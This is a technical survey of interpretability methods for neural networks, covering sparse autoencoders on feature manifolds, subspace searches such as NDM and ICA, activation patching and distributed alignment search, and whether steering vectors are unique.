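Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the general version. If a feature fills a patch of a d-dimensional sphere of radius t, and only k < d directions may be active at once, the number of directions needed for an error of ε grows at least like (t/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a circle with one active direction, that is t/ε. Once k reaches d, a single set of axes is enough, but the usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients is still lower with extra directions,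 as the last column shows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that a toy SAE's loss fell slightly as it covered a circle with more directions. They warn that SAEs may do this instead of representing rarer features.

If the weekday data instead lie on seven spokes, seven directions with one active at a time reconstruct every point exactly, and no other seven directions do. Assuming sparsity therefore identifies the directions, while assuming independence still identifies only the plane. So "one subspace" and "seven directions" can both be correct descriptions of the weekdays, depending on the assumption.

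### Capture and tiling

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the circle example to many concepts at once. They model an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own low-dimensional curve or surface, which they call a manifold:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … , with mᵢ on the surface Mᵢ

If every surface is a ray from the origin, this is the usual model with one direction per concept. In general, a surface spans k dimensions, where k can be larger than its intrinsic dimension. A circle, for example, has one intrinsic dimension but spans two.

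An SAE *captures* a surface if one fixed group of at most k dictionary entries reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. Otherwise, the SAE *tiles* the surface with entries that respond to different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, roughly one entry is active per region. In dilution, overlapping groups of entries are active, and no small group covers the surface.

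Their main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that k dictionary entries span exactly the subspace of the surface, that the SAE's reconstruction error is at most λ, and that the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two entries, satisfies

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Then an idealised decoder captures the surface with an error proportional to λ. The coherence condition is another form of the classical condition for unique sparse codes, k < ½(1 + 1/μ). In the proof, z is the SAE's code and z* is the code that uses only the k entries in the group. Both reconstruct the point to within λ, so D(z − z*) has length at most λ. Under the coherence condition, the coefficients in z outside the group therefore sum to at most a multiple of λ, and dropping them changes the reconstruction only slightly.

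The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the problem. For a circle, k = 2 and μ must be below 1/3. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, so this condition excludes every tiling in the table. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains a suitable pair of directions, without showing that training would find one. It doesn't determine the axes either, because any perpendicular pair in the plane works equally well.

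Nonnegative coefficients make the condition harder to meet, because two directions can then cover only part of a circle around the origin. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with two entries covered the whole circle by shifting it with its bias, but both entries were then active on every point. In a model with many concepts, the SAE would have to undo that shift whenever the concept was absent, so both entries would almost always be active.

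### From synthetic shapes to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. They placed six versions of each in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and made each sample by adding points from four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries, of which 3 to 25 were active.

Small groups of entries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active. With fewer active, unrelated shapes shared entries, and having many more active led to dilution. Even in the best case, capture can't have been complete, because four shapes span 10.5 dimensions on average and so need more than four active entries. The benchmark is also easier than superposition. All 48 shapes together span only 126 dimensions, so an invertible linear map could in principle separate them.

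Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. None of the SAEs captured these concepts compactly. The variance explained kept rising as the team added features, well beyond the number of dimensions each concept spans. Some features for years responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The team places these SAEs in the dilution regime.

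Dalili and Mahdavi tried to avoid this fragmentation by replacing single decoder directions with small learned subspaces. For months in Mistral 7B, two subspaces accounted for 67% of the response among the units selected for months, and one of them contained the complete ring. The twelve main features of an ordinary SAE accounted for 28%. On GPT-2, however, their method reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs.

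### Grouping features by when they are active

If an SAE has tiled a surface, we have to find out which features belong together. Similar decoder directions are an unreliable guide, because two features that capture a plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues look at co-activation instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

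p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum is over pairs. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when features i and j are independent given all the others, so the model ignores correlations that arise only through a third feature. Each regime should have its own pattern:

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
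| Capture | About k | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Much larger than k | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger than k | Mixed |

A standard algorithm then finds groups of strongly coupled features, whether the coupling is positive or negative. On Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for measurement error in scientific text. In a comparison on only nine features, the top three for each of three concepts, Ising couplings and a simpler co-activation score separated the concepts clearly, while decoder similarity did not.

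Strong coupling also doesn't prove that two features share a surface. If two separate concepts depend on each other directly, their features remain coupled after we account for all the other features. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one concept.

### Does tiling explain unstable features?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling can explain why SAEs from different seeds disagree, since many tilings fit the same surface equally well. It also explains why a larger dictionary replaces old features with narrower ones, and why changing a single feature can push an activation off the surface.

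But a flat circle can't produce much of the measured instability. As with the synthetic plane in the previous section, four evenly spaced directions are enough to match every direction from another run at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. A curve that leaves its plane allows more disagreement. If the amplitudes in Karkada and colleagues' formula fall as 1/n, the cosine between two points on the curve drops below 0.7 when they are only 19 degrees apart around the loop. With seven directions pointing at evenly spaced points on such a curve, about a quarter of the directions from a randomly shifted run would have no match.

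It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Many of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 responded to spelling, and spelling patterns don't obviously lie on any curve. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether the features that tile curves are the ones that fail to reappear.

They compared SAEs of different types. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the codes for inputs from a single concept, such as colours, were arranged very similarly in every SAE. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry even though the features differ. But much of this agreement may follow from accurate reconstruction. If two SAEs reconstruct the same circle of activations, both codes must contain that circle, even if the SAEs have learned nothing in common about which features belong together.

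### One span, several coordinates

A curve has a unique span, the smallest subspace that contains it, but the coordinate along the curve can be chosen in many ways. We can measure position on a circle from any starting point and in either direction, or replace θ by θ + 0.3 sin θ, which also goes round exactly once. Requiring equal numbers of inputs per degree would fix the spacing, but not the starting point or the direction.

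A span can also represent more than one concept. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the angle in the weekday plane showed the day, and the distance from the centre showed how definitely the text indicated it. The plane therefore represents both the weekday and certainty about the weekday. Deleting the plane would remove both, so that intervention couldn't tell us which one the model had been using.

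## Do unsupervised searches for subspaces find real ones?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday plane by grouping SAE features and then looking for circles. A more direct approach is to split the whole activation space into subspaces without training an SAE or naming any concept. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, do this with neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, use classical ICA to look for single directions. Either method can return a split whether or not the network has one, so we need to know how much of the result comes from the method.

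### Mutually exclusive groups

NDM starts from the observation that features that never occur together can share dimensions, in superposition, without interfering. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so the features for all possible previous tokens form a mutually exclusive group. The topic of the text can occur with almost any previous token, so it belongs to a different group. Huang and Hahn expect a network to represent each group in its own subspace, with the group's features in superposition and the subspaces orthogonal to each other.

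One test used a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, directions from different groups were perpendicular, and each group took up five dimensions. This setup suits independent subspace analysis (ISA) because each group is irreducible and independent of the other.

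Whether the groups were at right angles depended on the data and on the number of dimensions available. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, directions from the two groups overlapped slightly. With four groups in only ten dimensions, two of the groups shared a subspace.

*Transformers learn factored representations* gives some support from small transformers trained to predict the next token. Five hidden processes generated the training sequences, and their outputs were combined into single tokens. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions in total, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242. The transformers used about 10, with the processes in perpendicular subspaces. But they had 120 dimensions available, so fitting the processes in didn't require superposition between groups.

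### How NDM searches

For GPT-2, the method has four steps:

1. Multiply every activation h by an orthogonal matrix R, which starts as the identity, and divide the 768 coordinates of Rh into 24 blocks of 32.
2. For each activation and each block, find the nearest other activation, comparing only the coordinates in that block.
3. Adjust R to reduce the distances to these neighbours.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs that exceed a threshold, and stop when none do.

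With (Rhₙ)ₛ for the part of activation n in block s, and n* for its nearest neighbour in that block, step 3 is

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rhₙ*)ₛ‖, subject to RᵀR = I

Suppose one group has three feature directions in the xy-plane and another has one along the z-axis. In the xy-plane, the activations fall on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. If a block instead combines x with z, the activations spread over the whole xz-plane and their neighbours are further away.

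The link to ISA comes from total correlation, which measures the dependence among all the blocks X₁, …, X_S at once:

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X)

The total correlation C is zero exactly when the blocks are independent. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the entropy H(X) of the whole activation, so C falls whenever the sum of the block entropies falls. A standard estimator computes entropy from the average logarithm of nearest-neighbour distances, so shorter distances suggest lower entropy and lower total correlation. ISA minimises the same sum of entropies after whitening, so NDM is an ISA estimator restricted to perpendicular subspaces of unwhitened activations.

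Huang and Hahn call this argument heuristic, partly because they leave out the logarithm, which did not help in their preliminary experiments. But leaving it out can change the answer. For example, suppose two planes are independent, one with coordinates a₁ and a₂ that each have a spread of 1, and the other with coordinates b₁ and b₂ that each have a spread of 9. With many samples, neighbour distances in a plane grow with the square root of the area that the points cover. The summed distances are therefore proportional to 1 + 9 = 10 for the correct split and 3 + 3 = 6 for the wrong split, {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂}. NDM scores the wrong split better unless the dependence within the true planes shortens distances by more than 40%.

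With logarithms, the spreads would cancel, because log 1 + log 9 = log 3 + log 3, and only the dependence would matter. Whitening would also solve the problem. The merging step gives some protection, since it can detect that the wrong blocks depend on each other. It would then combine all four coordinates, which fails to separate the two planes but doesn't split either one.

### Tests with known answers

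Given only the toy network's activations, NDM returned two six-dimensional blocks, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. (Each group spans five dimensions, but Huang and Hahn started from two-dimensional blocks, so every block had an even number of dimensions.) NDM also found the right blocks for four groups in 12 dimensions. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, the result was close but imperfect because the search got stuck in local minima. To escape them, Huang and Hahn had to repeatedly re-mix pairs of poor blocks at random, which did not help on language models in preliminary tests.

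Nobody knows the true subspaces of GPT-2, but earlier work had traced how it solves two simple tasks. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn chose five places where they knew what information the model was carrying, such as the previous token. They replaced one block's values with those from a prompt in which that information differed, and measured the effect on the prediction. (Whether such replacements show what a model really uses is a question for the next section.)

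If a single block carries the information, nearly all the effect should come from that block. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block has all of it. A large block could score well just by containing everything, so they also divided the effects by each block's dimension and by its variance. Averaged over all tests and versions, the scores were:

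| How the space was split | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two orders | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

The strongest baseline adapts the SAE clusters of Engels and colleagues. It takes the main directions of each cluster's reconstructions, after removing the directions taken from earlier clusters.

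In the clearest case, replacing one 64-dimensional block changed the model's preference between the two names by 3.60, and no other block changed it by more than 0.03. But for the name of the person mentioned twice, NDM scored lower than the SAE clusters, 0.50 against 0.74 before any adjustment for size.

Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings by their scores on these same tests, but that doesn't explain NDM's lead, because 22 of the 24 settings they tried beat the best result for SAE clusters. However, the tests give little evidence of exactly where a block's boundaries lie, since a block that includes some unrelated directions can still concentrate the effect.

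They also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that contradict what the model knows. One prompt says that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks for his field again. Qwen repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the values in one 256-dimensional block with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model knows nothing, raised this to 100%. Using values from a prompt that removed only the support for the false answer had no effect. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Random and PCA splits mostly produced blocks that responded to both changes. Huang and Hahn caution that the mechanisms in these models are unknown, so a block might, for instance, carry the person's identity rather than the knowledge itself.

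### How many subspaces does GPT-2 have?

The number of blocks depends on the merging threshold. These are the results for the largest neighbour search and the longer of two merging intervals:

| Threshold | Blocks in layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 | Average concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 11, 11, 12, 13 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 12, 15, 14, 15 | 0.71 |

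The highest two thresholds score the same but give different numbers of subspaces, so the tests can't show which number is right. The threshold was easy to choose in the toy network with four groups, because blocks from the same group scored about 0.5 for mutual information per dimension and all other pairs scored below 0.03. GPT-2's block count keeps changing as the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.05, which suggests that its scores have no such gap.

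A threshold per dimension also lets large blocks depend heavily on each other. At a threshold of 0.04, two blocks of 128 dimensions can share about 10.2 nats (14.8 bits) of information without being merged, assuming the estimator uses natural logarithms, as it usually does. Identifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes at most 15.6 bits, so both blocks could contain nearly all the information needed to identify the current token and still count as separate.

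This may be happening in layer 4. Huang and Hahn found blocks there for the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. But five of the 11 blocks, which together have 512 of the 768 dimensions, mostly reflect the last few tokens. For one input, two 128-dimensional blocks overlapped in what they encoded: one indicated a first name and the other indicated exactly "John". If both blocks reveal the current token, they aren't independent, and exact ISA would merge them.

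NDM can't determine single directions within a block, because rotating the block's axes leaves every neighbour distance the same. The 13 blocks in layer 9 leave 28,288 angles undetermined, about 10% of the total. Huang and Hahn avoid this problem by interpreting whole blocks, using similarities that don't depend on the axes.

Perpendicular blocks can also miss independent subspaces that aren't perpendicular to each other. NDM must then either merge them or accept some dependence between blocks. Conversely, in *Transformers learn factored representations*, the transformers kept the five processes in perpendicular subspaces even when one process influenced the next, which made their states correlated. A search for independent blocks might merge such subspaces because of the correlation, even though the network keeps them separate.

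Huang and Hahn did not measure whether NDM finds the same subspaces with different seeds, texts or starting block sizes. They did find that the text affects the scores. The average concentration was 0.61 with activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, and 0.71 with activations from MiniPile, a more varied collection. They report little testing of the starting block size, and note that starting points mattered a lot in a variant of NDM that splits blocks instead of merging them. The main version always starts from the network's own coordinates, which in Qwen already gave many nearly independent blocks. Repeated runs might therefore agree because they share a starting point.

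### ICA on language models

ICA avoids the restriction to perpendicular directions because it whitens the activations first. Until recently, it had a poor record on language models. Liu and Han attribute this partly to standard software, which often failed to converge on a layer and left few usable components. They collected a million activations from each layer of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B and made three changes to FastICA:

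- They scaled every activation to length one, because a few extremely long activations otherwise dominate the fit.
- They accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stopped changing, instead of waiting for the slowest one.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

With the first two changes, the number of GPT-2 layers that converged rose from 2 to 10 out of 12. Scaling alone gave 8.

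The scaling has some theoretical support, because it removes any random scale that all the sources share and that would make them dependent.

Convergence is still weak evidence that the components are real. ICA converged on 9 layers with only 1,000 scaled activations, the same number of layers as with 100,000, though 1,000 is not many more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions. ICA is known to fit spurious spikes when samples are that scarce. Liu and Han call components stable if they stopped changing within one run, but another run might not find the same ones.

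The baseline was random directions, along which the activations looked nearly Gaussian. The activations were much less Gaussian along ICA's directions, and SAE directions lay in between. But ICA would find directions less Gaussian than random ones even in noise. In n samples of whitened Gaussian noise with d dimensions, a direction aimed at a single sample has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n. For a million samples, that is 0.6 in GPT-2 and about 4 in a layer with 2,000 dimensions.

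Most of ICA's components pass this stricter test. Liu and Han labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each model by hand. Of the 50 from Qwen, 44 had an excess kurtosis above 4, and many were above 100. The annotators rated the labels of the other six as low-confidence or unclear. Across the three models, 127 of the 150 components received high-confidence labels, and a second annotator who wrote new test prompts fully supported 121 of those labels.

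ICA and SAEs find related directions, but rarely the same ones. In each model's sample, the median ICA component had a cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.44 with its closest SAE feature, far above chance but well below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. ICA was competitive with SAEs at predicting a text's category from a few coordinates, and better than PCA. Deleting a few ICA components also affected one category more selectively than deleting the same number of SAE features, but this advantage disappeared when more were deleted.

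The number of components can also affect the conclusions. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to 25 text-embedding models. They used pairs of texts with a known difference, such as a sentence and its translation. In some models, one of 32 components held much of the difference between English and French. Models with a more concentrated difference tended to do better at matching translations. But for questions and answers in Bulgarian, the correlation between concentration and performance was 0.29 with 32 components and −0.48 with 64.

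One could turn ICA's directions into subspaces by grouping the components that remain dependent, as in the ICA-first approach to ISA. Comparing those subspaces with NDM's would show how much NDM's orthogonality requirement matters.

### Controls for subspace searches

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability claims need the same safeguards as other statistical claims. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. For subspace searches, four controls would help to separate structure in the network from structure that the method creates:

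| Control | Result we should expect | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the activations at random, search, then undo the rotation | The same subspaces | The search depends on its starting coordinates |
| Shuffle the data to remove dependence | No merged blocks | The threshold is too low for the estimator's errors |
| Search an untrained network | Different or weaker subspaces | The text or the architecture explains the result |
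| Plant subspaces in the data | The planted subspaces | The search misses subspaces that exist |

Random rotation matters most for NDM. It differs from the random split in Huang and Hahn's tests, which showed that NDM beats an arbitrary choice of blocks but not that it would find the same blocks in a second run. To compare two runs, we can measure how much their subspaces overlap and compare that with the overlap expected by chance, which in GPT-2 is 17% for two blocks of 128 dimensions and 4% for two blocks of 32.

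We can make the shuffled control by permuting the values of each principal component separately across activations. This preserves each component's variance but removes all dependence between components. Any mutual information NDM still estimates between its blocks is then an error, and the merging threshold should be higher than that. ICA needs a different control because the shuffled components may still be non-Gaussian, and ICA would then be right to return them. Gaussian noise with the same covariance avoids this problem.

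Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs still find features for single words in untrained networks. Of the 150 ICA components that Liu and Han labelled, 54 were tied mainly to single words, and ICA might find many of the same ones in an untrained network. Finding the components that depend on a longer context would be more surprising.

Huang and Hahn's toy networks test whether a search recovers known subspaces, but they have at most 64 dimensions. We could make a more realistic test from GPT-2's own activations by taking the blocks found in one run of the search and shuffling each block intact across activations, independently of the others. A new activation might then combine the previous-token block from one text with the topic block from another. The blocks would be exactly independent but keep their internal structure, so a new search from a random start should recover them or split them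 further. If it mixed them instead, the search would be at fault, because we would know the correct boundaries.

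## Does intervening on a model settle which subspace it uses?

Activation statistics show how activations vary, but not how later layers use that variation. Two directions can have identical statistics even when only one of them affects the output. To tell them apart, researchers change part of an activation, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs.

### Swapping part of an activation

The standard test is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. We run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. We then replace part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's and continue the base run from there. If P = UUᵀ is the projection onto the subspace we want to test, the new activation is

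h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

so everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its value from the base.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the effect of such swaps with the predictions of a simple algorithm. In one task, a network receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The candidate algorithm works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two answers. If the base and source differ in the first answer, swapping the subspace for that answer should flip the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

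In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions in the subspace. DAS then uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the layer's activations, without changing the network's weights, so that swapping that number of rotated coordinates has the predicted effects as often as possible.

A small network that computes "p and q" shows why the rotation matters. Its two neurons hold the input vector (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying p from the source should change the output to "true". Copying the first neuron gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false", but copying the direction that carries p gives 1.88, which changes it to "true".

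In the equality task, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer of a 16-neuron network, while groups of individual neurons reached at most 73%. But perfect accuracy doesn't determine how many dimensions the subspace has. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and looked for a subspace that represents whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". In layer 9, subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions all reached 100% accuracy.

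Perfect accuracy on interventions doesn't confirm that a subspace represents the intended concept. The subspace found in BERT for the relation between two words could be split almost perfectly into two parts that identified the words, so BERT was storing the words and not the relation between them. The paper reports the best of three seeds for each setting and doesn't compare the subspaces found in the three runs.

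### A patch that works through an unused pathway

When we patch along a direction v, we measure how much two activations differ along v and add that difference along v. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out that one part of v can supply the difference while another part produces the effect.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the activations vary only in x₁, with x₂ always 0, and the output depends only on x₂. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0), their difference is (2, 0), which has a component of √2 along v = (1, 1)/√2. Adding √2·v = (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1), which changes x₂ from 0 to 1.

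| What we patch | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x₂ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

Makelov and colleagues call x₁ causally disconnected, because it doesn't affect the output, and x₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their combination does. DAS searches for directions that have an effect when patched, so it will find the combined direction, although the network never uses x₁.

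Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 with the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier work had shown that attention heads pass on which name came first through the activations between blocks, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. This MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on the rest of the network. They ran DAS on the activations between blocks and on the MLP's hidden values, and measured how much of the right name's advantage over the wrong one each patch removed. A score above 100% means that the wrong name had the advantage on average.

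| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Between blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later steps ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(Between blocks, "later steps" means three attention heads that earlier work had identified as important for the task.)

Part of the MLP direction has no effect alone, but removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the two-dimensional example. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. When one component passes a feature to another, they expect most MLPs between the two to contain such directions.

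### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They obtained similar results on GPT-2 but rejected the word "illusion". The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a model often spreads a signal over several components, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

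Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one, and patching either changes the output from x to the source's x′. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the part of the h₃ direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the effect.

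That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect, but it does the same for the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. So the test can't pick out the illusory direction in this network either way.

Perfect accuracy can't either. Patching along a unit vector v changes the output to exactly x′ whenever

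(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1

The directions with perfect accuracy form curves on the unit sphere, so there are infinitely many of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes the role of h₃, and the other two axes become one disconnected direction and one dormant direction. So in this network, we can call a direction illusory only if we assume that the neurons are the right units.

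We can even describe the two-dimensional example this way. The coordinates along the two diagonals are always equal, and the output is their difference divided by √2, so we could say that both diagonals carry the feature and their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models.

Patching the whole activation changes the output of the toy network but not that of the two-dimensional one, and this difference doesn't depend on the choice of axes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) relies on this comparison to conclude that the network does not itself produce the effect of the subspace patch if patching the whole activation leaves the dormant part unchanged. By this standard, the direction in GPT-2's MLP is an artifact.

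### Patches the network could have produced

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, often produce activations unlike those the network produces naturally. With compass headings, for example, combining the east coordinate of (1, 0) with the north coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle of headings. Swapping the whole plane avoids this.

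Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. They note that the harm depends on the claim being made. They reduced the divergence without losing accuracy by adding a training term that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this term reduces divergence in general without targeting the pernicious part. The length of a patch is also a poor indicator of pernicious divergence, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations. In the two-dimensional example, the patch has length √2 and the natural difference has length 2.

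Independence between subspaces would solve the problem. If the part of an activation inside a subspace is independent of the rest, combining that part from the source with the rest of the base activation gives an activation that could occur naturally. Huang and Hahn give this as one reason to trust their patching scores on GPT-2, although their subspaces were only partly independent.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

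DAS normally allows only rotations, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, doesn't require this. We could apply any invertible function φ to the activation, swap some entries of φ(h) and then apply φ⁻¹. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on φ, any algorithm for a task can match any network perfectly if:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are,
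- different inputs give different activations in every layer,
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output,
- the layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, φ can compute the input from the activation, and φ⁻¹ can return an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match then results from what φ computes, so we learn little about the network from it. Nonlinear ICA has a similar problem, since an unrestricted map can extract independent components from any data.

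Sutter and colleagues tested this by using trainable invertible networks as φ to match Pythia models to an algorithm for the names task. The algorithm has a single variable, the order of the names. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

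By the theorem, a suitable φ exists, but it may not work on new data. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map did poorly on the test set. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard.

A linear map can fail to match well, so a good match is informative, but linearity doesn't remove the problem completely. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes had higher accuracy than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise accuracy above chance on small random networks, but it could once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input.

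If we consider only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, though there are some in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simpler map and a more accurate one.

### Are steering directions unique?

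Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to a model's activations to strengthen a trait such as formality. A common choice for v is the average difference between activations for prompts with and without the trait. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that many other vectors would work equally well. For a small α, adding αv changes the logits (the scores behind the next-token probabilities) by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has about the same effect as v.

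The argument works only if such a v₀ exists, and it may not. J has more rows than columns, because the vocabulary is larger than the activation, so J need not map any direction to zero. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that every later component ignores. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but that method can't detect more than 200 active dimensions, and it doesn't measure J.

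Their experiments covered five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v hardly changed the trait scores that automatic classifiers gave the outputs, but it changed the logits, and therefore the model's predictions, much more. A perpendicular vector as long as v shifted Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as steering itself did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compare adding a perpendicular vector with replacing v by a random vector of equal length. Adding the perpendicular vector had a smaller effect, which they take as evidence of equivalence. But replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far, so we should expect the ratio of the first effect to the second to be about 0.71 even if the model treated all directions alike. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73.

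They then compared v with the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores were similar. This could mean that very different directions have the same effect, or that neither direction changed the trait much.

Directions found by different methods can be closer than this. In GPT-2's activations between blocks, the direction that DAS found had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the three attention heads were most sensitive to. That is far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance, but the two directions are still 39 degrees apart.

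### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal evidence, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do the activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
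| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in that run | The change works on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. An SAE's reconstruction error and the automatic descriptions of its features are observational evidence, while deleting a component is an intervention.

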